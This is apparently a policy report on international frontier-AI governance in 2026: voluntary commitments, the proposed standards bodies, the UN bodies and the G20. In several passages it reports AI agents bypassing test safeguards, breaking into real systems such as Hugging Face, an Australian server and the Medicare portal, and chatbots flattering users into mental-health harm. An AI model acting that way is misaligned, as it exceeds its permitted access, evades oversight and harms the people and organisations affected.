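The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and the reviewers could weigh the evidence as they liked, so another panel might have graded differently. Still, the top of its ranking resembles that of Stelling and colleagues, and both found that thresholds are rarely measurable and that few companies allow independent checks on whether they have kept their promises. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group.

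### The earlier promises to the White House

The Biden administration had already tried voluntary commitments at home. Fifteen companies agreed to eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, protecting the models' weights and rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used evidence published up to the end of 2024 to check whether each company had done what it promised. Two team members scored every company separately, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%.

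Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, though a company might guard its weights well and prefer not to explain how. Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, which is harder to excuse because a reward does not work if nobody knows about it.

Even the good scores do not prove that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report publicly what they did about each promise, especially what they would not have done otherwise. The Seoul commitments also call for public transparency about implementation, but they provide no common reporting format and no one to check the reports. The White House Accord of September 2026 has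 similar gaps.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy included a promise to pause if the company could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, a few days after the New Delhi summit. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

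Anthropic argues that if it paused while its competitors carried on, the world would get equally dangerous models a little later, from companies that had done less to make them safe, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to improve matters. The new policy still includes regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, and the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute graded it above every other framework.

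One of those reviewers nevertheless wrote that the retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers' main objection is that conditional promises can leave every company free to continue. Three companies might each promise to pause if the other two do. Each would see the others still training and continue, and all three would have kept their promises. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, complained that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

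How much was lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have kept the old promise. If it would have abandoned the promise as soon as a pause became expensive, the new policy is at least more honest. But outsiders could have recognised a breach of the old promise fairly easily. Under the new policy, Anthropic judges how close its competitors are, and outsiders would find it hard to show that it was wrong.

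It is also unclear whether the change broke the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below the threshold, with no exception for competition. But they also reserved the right to let their approaches evolve, and Anthropic published its change. A court or regulator would normally settle such a dispute, but the commitments gave nobody that role.

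The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause. These four are among the six companies whose frameworks METR had credited with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But the proposals require well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. They leave open what would trigger the pause and who would decide when it should end.

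### The institutes that test models

Britain and the United States announced government institutes for testing AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members included Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, but not China.

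In a joint test, several institutes run the same kinds of questions on the same model and compare their results. This shows whether a difference in results comes from the model or from how an institute tested it. Joint testing also lets an institute in Singapore check how a model behaves in languages that British testers do not speak. The first exercise used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which the institutes could run themselves because it is open-weight.

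Government AI institutes can test a closed model such as Claude only if the developer gives them access, usually before release if the test is to affect the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda in 2024 that let the American institute examine their models directly. Wang and colleagues found no similar arrangement with the US government at the other 14 companies they studied. A company that no longer likes such an agreement can usually stop cooperating.

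The company also influences what the testers see and when. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. If a model is dangerous during that period, a test before public release comes too late. The institutes also have no general power to stop a launch.

The home government's attitude also matters to an institute in a host state. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold their newest models from Britain's institute, British officials had no legal power to demand Anthropic's. The EU is an exception within the network because its AI Office can demand access by law. Other members could pass similar laws, but a small country would find them hard to enforce.

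### What the summits have achieved

The summits have produced results faster than the EU's legislation or the UN's negotiations. Companies accepted the Seoul commitments less than seven months after the Bletchley summit, and more than half of them had published safety frameworks within another ten months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules for frontier models until August 2026. The UN spent well over a decade on its code of conduct for multinationals and never adopted it.

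Company chiefs also attend the summits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared on stage with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi (Jett and Perlo (2026), *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). Eight months later, Altman declined to appear before the Australian parliamentary committee. This suggests that governments can get a company chief to a summit when they cannot get him to a hearing, though the comparison is a little unfair because the committee wanted Altman to answer for a hacking incident, while Modi was offering him a huge market.

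The Bletchley meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm. About 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A government that cannot afford its own testing institute can use the same evidence as Britain or the United States. But the report depends largely on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish, so governments cannot use it to find out what a company is keeping secret.

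Perhaps most importantly, safety frameworks have moved from voluntary promises into law. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to give the AI Office a framework, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for OpenAI or Google, but it gives their lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of the next version of their frameworks.

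## The companies' proposal for a US-led forum

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led global body to govern AI, with China as a member. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a formal framework in which the leading governments would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate their policies on high-risk uses. By late September the idea had narrowed to a standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with no government in charge and no reported role for any foreign state.

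### From a body with China to a forum of democracies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called for a US-led coalition in 2024, but as a defence against authoritarian governments. He warned that if those governments took the lead in AI, they could force companies to share user data and develop new cyberweapons of their own. According to Fortune (2024), his coalition would protect its lead through better security, far more data centres and power plants, and rules on AI exports and foreign investment.

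Including China, as OpenAI suggested in May, would help because China is home to many of the strongest developers outside the United States, and a rule that binds only American companies could help their Chinese competitors catch up. The difficulty is that China would have to join a body led by its main rival.

The companies presented their idea to heads of government on 17 June, at a lunch during the G7 summit in Évian. The Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models, issued five days earlier, had shown how suddenly access to a model could end. Altman sat between President Trump and Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, and was the first executive to speak, an OpenAI official told Semafor. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes his warning to the leaders: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Demis Hassabis, then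 head of Google DeepMind, asked for a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different sets of rules.

Reports disagree about who proposed the forum. Semafor credits Altman, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, citing CNBC's unnamed sources, reports that Amodei and Hassabis asked for the coalition. The three seem to have wanted much the same thing. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead the forum, and compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair.

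By this point the plan no longer included China. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that the forum would be for "the different democratic countries". Amodei also wanted countries to agree on rules that would exclude China from trade in chips and hardware. If China could not buy the group's chips, its government would have little reason to let the group inspect its laboratories. It is also unclear which countries would count as democratic, since the leader seated next to Altman at the lunch first took power in a military coup.

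Altman set out his version in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. His condition for taking part was following the rules, and he wrote that everyone on Earth should benefit from the technology. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, arguing that rival powers had managed to govern a dangerous technology together. This left room for China, at least in principle. But if the United States led the forum, it would presumably have a large say in whether China could join.

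### Standards in exchange for access

Altman's forum would include government representatives, independent technical experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). It would establish accepted standards, provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules." Altman also wanted it to guard against the commercial pressure that leads companies to race unsafely.

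Under this bargain, a country such as Kenya might agree to protect the models it uses from theft and to report misuse. In return, its hospitals and banks could count on having the newest models. After the June order, many governments would have found this attractive. Lehane said he hoped the standards would help to ensure "continued access to the frontier models."

However, the companies cannot offer this alone. Anthropic had contracts with foreign customers in June, and Lutnick's letter overrode them all in one evening. The bargain would be reliable only if the United States promised not to cut off members that followed the rules, and the reported versions of the plan include no such promise. The G7's discussion of "trusted partners" did not produce one either.

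The bargain also works better on countries than on developers. Altman described the forum as a governance mechanism over the laboratories, but its one clear sanction, loss of access to models, would fall mainly on their customers. A government that breaks the rules could lose access to GPT-6, but the forum could hardly cut OpenAI off from its own model. To discipline a developer, the forum would need member states to close their markets to the company, or its home state to order a change.

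The proposal also leaves open how the forum would vote, including whether the United States would have a veto and whether companies would vote at all. It does not specify who would fund the forum, though companies that did could expect some influence over it. It gives nobody a clear right to inspect a data centre or question a company's staff. SiliconANGLE points out that outsiders can see little of how companies train models, so a company could secretly speed up development while claiming to follow the standards. The proposal lists no penalties and sets out no procedure for a country that thinks the forum has unfairly excluded it.

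Amodei prefers something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that approves aircraft designs before airlines may use them. Such a regulator would be stricter than a forum that sets standards. It would also be national, because the agency's powers come from American law.

### The precedent in *The AI Power Paradox*

Bremmer and Suleyman had already argued in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), on practical grounds, that companies should take part in talks alongside governments. They reasoned that companies control the technology and understand it better than officials do, so an agreement among governments alone would be badly informed and hard to carry out. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, at the time and would have been among those invited.

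The essay proposed a scientific body to report on AI, an arrangement between the United States and China to limit the most dangerous competition, and a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to respond when AI threatened international stability. The proposed board was modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney also used as a comparison three years later.

Bremmer and Suleyman differed from the Évian plan on membership. They thought AI governance had to be "impermeable", because a single dangerous system outside the rules could harm everyone. A forum of democracies would be permeable from the start, because China is outside it and Chinese companies publish the weights of capable models.

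### Would the companies write their own rules?

Brookings, a Washington think tank, suspects that the companies want common standards mainly because different national rules are bad for business. It argues that they would prefer purely technical standards, which would solve their problem while letting governments appear to act. Brookings also wants standards for how companies behave, such as rules on outside developers' access to computing power and audits of the companies' conduct. Companies, governments and civil society would write these together, and governments would oversee the whole process.

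Companies have to take part because much of the relevant knowledge exists only inside them. An official who has never trained a frontier model may write a test that every model passes or one that measures the wrong thing. The companies' competing interests also make it harder for them to conspire. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company will usually benefit from enforcing it.

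This defence does not cover rules that burden newcomers more than they burden any established company. For example, a testing requirement that costs $50 million would be a minor expense for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but could stop a start-up. For such rules, it matters whether people without a financial interest in the result can outvote the companies, and Altman's mention of independent experts does not show that they could.

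### American leadership or a global agency

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, replied to Altman within days in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). Both had served on the UN's advisory body on AI. They were struck that Altman's article did not mention the United Nations, although a UN dialogue on AI open to every country was about to hold its first session. They accept that a US-led forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but they think companies "should not set the terms on which humanity is governed."

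They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency instead. It would keep a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build the capacity to regulate, and give them a place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. States such as Britain, India, Japan and Switzerland could start it without waiting for every country to agree, and the United States and China could join later.

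The argument for American leadership is that only the United States has ever switched off a frontier model worldwide. The agency Chesterman and Hall propose could tell Kenya that a model was dangerous, but if it started without the United States, none of its members could order OpenAI to withdraw that model everywhere. Chesterman and Hall concede that both great powers are indispensable in the long run.

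However, American leadership is only useful in this way if the American government will use its power to enforce the forum's standards. In June it acted under no published standard and consulted no ally. A forum that it led could leave the United States as free to cut off foreigners as before, while making its decisions look international. Host states would gain more if the United States also had to follow the forum's rules, but the companies cannot offer them that.

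### Access as a reward for allies

If good standing in the forum brings access to the best models, the United States could use membership to reward its friends. A country with a good record on AI safety might lose its place over a trade dispute or a vote at the UN. Lehane's reference to democratic countries makes this worry more reasonable, because a country's type of government does not determine how well it guards a model's weights.

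One argument for the forum is that access to American models already depends on the US government's goodwill. Britain is one of the closest US allies, yet its AI institute lost early access to some of these models in September. Published conditions would be better than private requests and letters, even if the United States wrote most of the conditions. Another argument is that a careful company should not sell some capabilities, such as the ability to hack into banks, to everyone.

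Countries that the forum turned away could still use Chinese open-weight models. These are somewhat less capable than the best American models, but no foreign government can withdraw them. If the forum excluded many countries, it would push them towards models that its standards do not cover.

### Making the standards binding

Brookings also demands that the forum's agreements be enforceable, since "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." It cites two precedents from finance. The Financial Action Task Force can blacklist a country that ignores its standards on money laundering, and national regulators make banks follow the Basel III rules on capital.

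A voluntary standard can still be a useful first step, as the safety frameworks promised in Seoul were for California's law. Legislators can copy a detailed standard into law faster than they can write one. But both of Brookings' precedents rely on national authorities with legal powers, and American legislation is at an early stage. Tam, in *United States*, describes federal safeguards in late 2026 as largely voluntary, with several bipartisan bills on audits, incident reports and emergency shutdowns not yet law.

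Host states could also do the enforcing themselves. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa join EU members in making access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-release safety tests. This reverses Altman's bargain, because the companies would have to meet the countries' conditions.

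The threat would have some force because customers outside the United States accounted for a little over a third of Anthropic's sales in 2025, far more than any single host state could withhold. But the countries would have to act together, and each would be tempted to keep the newest model while the others went without it.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While diplomats discussed an international forum, the companies were also promoting an American standards body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report that on 14 July Hassabis published a framework for one, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Industry would fund the body, independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for cyber and biological dangers. Claims Journal's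 *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that the plan was praised by Microsoft's Satya Nadella and by Altman and Elon Musk, who are usually bitter rivals.

The federal government was to oversee this body. Fortune (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal under which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would also supervise the AI body. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed it in public, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government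 got further involved.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

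According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. Certifying auditors would fill a gap in the White House Accord, whose published milestones include no common standard for them.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does this, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The group had not settled membership either. The Authority would write the criteria for which models need evaluation, and the first round would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers. Some people in the industry worried that the criteria could later keep out competitors,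 especially open-source developers.

The candidates for its senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who led science policy under Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached both. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was under consideration as a scientific adviser. A respected chief executive would help the Authority gain credibility, but could not force a company to delay a profitable model.

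### How FINRA gets its power from the SEC

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. Brokerage firms pay for it and help write its rules. If a firm sells risky bonds to pensioners without explaining the risk, FINRA can inspect the firm, discipline it and even expel it. Expulsion is a serious threat because a firm generally cannot deal in securities with the public unless it belongs to FINRA.

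The SEC oversees FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, and Thomas explains that it can also add to them or delete parts of them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the firms it regulates do not have a majority.

Government approval also lets a private body bind companies by law. American courts do not allow Congress to hand lawmaking power to a private group outright, so an agency must be able to reject the group's rules. Thomas lists such bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the one for the grid. Fortune's description of the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to oversee these bodies therefore seems too narrow.

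A private body also has some advantages over an ordinary agency. It can pay engineers around $1 million a year, Thomas's benchmark for good ones, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Its board can also be more independent, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss the governors of a private non-profit.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws the less favourable lesson from finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. This view is compatible with Thomas's proposal, in which a public agency supervises the private body and can write a rule itself when the private body does not. It is a much stronger objection to the companies' plan, which has no public supervisor.

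### What the companies' plan lacks

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
| Rules | The SEC approves them, and they bind members by law | The companies would agree on them |
| Checking | FINRA inspects its members | Outside testers and certified auditors; its own testing undecided |
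| Penalties | Discipline, up to expulsion from the business | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not set out |

The most important difference is that a brokerage firm cannot leave FINRA and keep operating. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports do not set out any enforcement powers for the Authority. If OpenAI disagreed with a test result, it could presumably resign and release the model anyway. Resigning would be embarrassing, and big customers might object. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it has since released its most capable models yet, so embarrassment is probably a weak penalty.

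Competition law is another problem, because three rivals that agree not to release a model until it passes a common test are agreeing to hold back their products, even though this may protect the public. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or building defences against competitors. Without a waiver, the Authority might have to avoid agreements that would slow companies down.

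Congress could solve both problems by making membership compulsory and exempting safety coordination from antitrust law. In the meantime, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with antitrust protection. The government could then buy AI only from companies that meet the agreed standards. Membership would still be voluntary, but a company that left would lose a large customer.

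Host states would gain much less from either solution. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the American body's rules without giving them a vote, and he thinks Congress would never let a Chinese firm help to write them. The same would apply to Mistral. In the long run he favours Google's idea that each country should test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. A country with no frontier developer would have no models to test and would have to accept other countries' results.

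### The position in December 2026

As of early December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive for the Authority. The Reuters summary of the White House's December meeting on its accord, carried by The Standard, does not mention the Authority either. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors is the end of December, so the first auditors will probably start work before there is a body to certify them.

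Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. Outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The bill would give the US government real power to compel developers, though with a high threshold that suits Anthropic.

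Nobody has set up the international forum that Altman described in July. On 4 December King Charles launched a set of AI principles that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had helped draft, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

The closest thing to a forum that includes both companies and states is the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain signed in November along with ten companies. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this, and that the United States, China, Google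 and Meta have not signed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed even though their own government did not.

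## The United Nations, the G20 and the US–China talks

OpenAI and Anthropic could sign the Paris call without their government, but only states can join treaties or vote at the United Nations. Nearly every state is a member, so the UN is a natural place to look for rules that would apply to frontier developers everywhere. So far it has given governments a scientific report and a place to talk. The G20 has agreed on principles that discourage new regulators, and the United States and China have promised to set up a channel for AI accidents.

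### What the UN has built

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a high-level advisory body on AI. A year later it recommended creating a scientific body to assess the evidence and a forum where governments could discuss policy. Member states endorsed both ideas in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly created the two bodies in August 2025, as Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

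The scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, which the panel presented in July 2026. According to that report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The report also links chatbots that flatter their users to severe mental health harms.

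Another finding is that the amount of software work AI agents can do on their own is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The UN's next big meeting on AI comes ten months after the first. If the trend holds, agents will be able to do between 2.7 and 5.7 times as much by then as at the first meeting (2^(10/7) to 2^(10/4)).

The panel argues that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Its chairs nevertheless declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. They are probably right that recommendations would have caused a dispute among 193 governments. But a small ministry that learns from the report that control methods are lagging still has to work out for itself what to do.

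The panel has no power to demand documents from a company. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, reported that in September Guterres invited outside experts, including employees of frontier laboratories, to contribute to the panel's work. Employees who accept may know a great deal of unpublished information, but their employers can decide how much they share.

### The first Global Dialogue

The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first international meeting on AI in which all 193 member states could take part alongside companies, scientists and civil society. The General Assembly designed it as a place to exchange experience and discuss the panel's findings, so governments do not negotiate treaties there. The Assembly gave the Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget, so the organisers depend on voluntary contributions.

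Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and public institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' answer makes sense because many of them have little of these resources. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which found that more than 150 countries have no computing hub for AI.

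The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. When specialists discussed the results at a forum later in July, some saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. Others found the discussion abstract.

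Camelli and de Mooij had hoped that two sessions would produce a roadmap for governments to negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models. The first session, in Geneva, does not seem to have come close to that. The second is in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third, although it gave the scientific panel a three-year term.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

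Some governments wanted to go further. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and refers to AI systems that have bypassed test safeguards and broken into real-world systems.

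The Call asks companies for transparent safety protocols, mandatory tests before they deploy a model, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks that countries in every region have the scientific expertise to evaluate models, and that UN members consider an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring countries together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

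The threshold idea is the most original part of the Call and the least developed. If countries agreed to meet whenever a model could break into a well-defended hospital network without human help, someone would have to test for that ability. At present the developer usually tests first, often before releasing the model. The institution would learn that a model had crossed the threshold only if the company or its home state reported it, or if the institution could send its own testers. At the meeting, countries could share information and put pressure on the home state, but they could not switch the model off.

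Even a meeting would be some improvement on June, when foreign governments learned of the American order after it had taken effect. But governments have not developed the shared thresholds they promised in Seoul in 2024. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call does not define any thresholds either and creates no agency or testing regime.

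Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported the Call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Other signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Neither did Japan and India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

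The American and Chinese absences matter most, because without those two governments an institution could inspect almost none of the leading developers. The British and French absences are harder to explain, since both countries spoke in favour of public control of AI at the Security Council two days later, and France signed the Paris call in November. They may have preferred their own initiatives.

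AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objected to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the delay, but hacking laws are hard to apply when software breaks in against its maker's wishes, as Australia found, and Kenya cannot enforce American law. The two approaches are also compatible, since the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic when its president signed the Call.

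### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every member state. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions people no longer understood. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments should help make them.

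Amodei's requests were more specific, as reported by Hürriyet Daily News (2026). He asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. These requests are close to the Call's, although Amodei did not ask for a power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

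China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation and mechanisms for responding to emergencies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator. The Security Council could in theory order all states to regulate their AI companies, which is the only binding route through the UN that does not depend on each state's consent. However, the United States can veto any such decision as one of the Council's five permanent members.

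### The American case against a global regulator

Kratsios urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to share best practices, and there is a good case for this. To find out whether a model can help someone design a pathogen, a tester needs biologists, engineers, computing power and access to the model. Few countries have all of these, and the United States has the most. A UN agency would have to hire scarce experts away from national institutes or rely on those institutes' results. Several competent national testers can also catch one another's mistakes, while a single global tester's mistakes might spread to every country.

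A global body would probably be slow as well. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep pace with AI, and that its need for consensus pushes members towards the weakest text they can all accept. Correcting a bad rule could take as long as agreeing on it. Lutnick's June order may have been a mistake, but he withdrew it after 18 days, and 193 governments would be unlikely to reverse a decision that quickly.

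A majority of the body's members could use it to slow American companies down while some of them hid their own laboratories. Inspectors would see secrets that foreign intelligence services want. The companies might also capture the regulator, since a small secretariat would depend on their engineers to explain the technology and could write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. If companies capture one country's regulator, people can compare it with a better one elsewhere, but they could not do this with a single global regulator.

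But Kratsios's advice is hard to follow for a state with no frontier company. Kenya can hire experts, but an American company decides whether they see an unreleased model. Britain has done what he recommends better than almost anyone, and its institute still lost early access to some American models in September. Sharing best practices would also have been little help to Australia, which needed to know that an agent had entered a specific server, and when.

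Much depends on whether the United States uses its existing power to require its companies to test their models and report accidents. If it did, people in Kenya would benefit without any UN agency. Chatham House observes that the United States currently prefers to shield the industry from regulation. Foreign governments are therefore being asked to trust a system of national oversight that the United States, its main operator, has chosen not to build.

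But many of these states depend on the United States or China for technology, and Chatham House argues that fear of losing access has made them less willing to support tough governance. The ranking in Geneva also suggests this. A government may drop its demand for inspections if someone offers to build a data centre that it needs more.

### The G20 and the Carolina Principles

The United States held the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. Technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September. Before the meeting, a White House official said that the United States would ask members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended the meeting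 in person.

The meeting ended with agreement on the Carolina Principles, which urge members to write rules sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators, and work more closely with companies when assessing technologies, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Sector rules work well for many businesses that use AI, since a health regulator can supervise a diagnostic tool and a banking regulator can supervise a lending model. They work less well for frontier developers, whose models are used in every sector and whose internal tests fall outside any one sector. No sectoral regulator would have been monitoring OpenAI's agent when it ended up in the Medicare portal.

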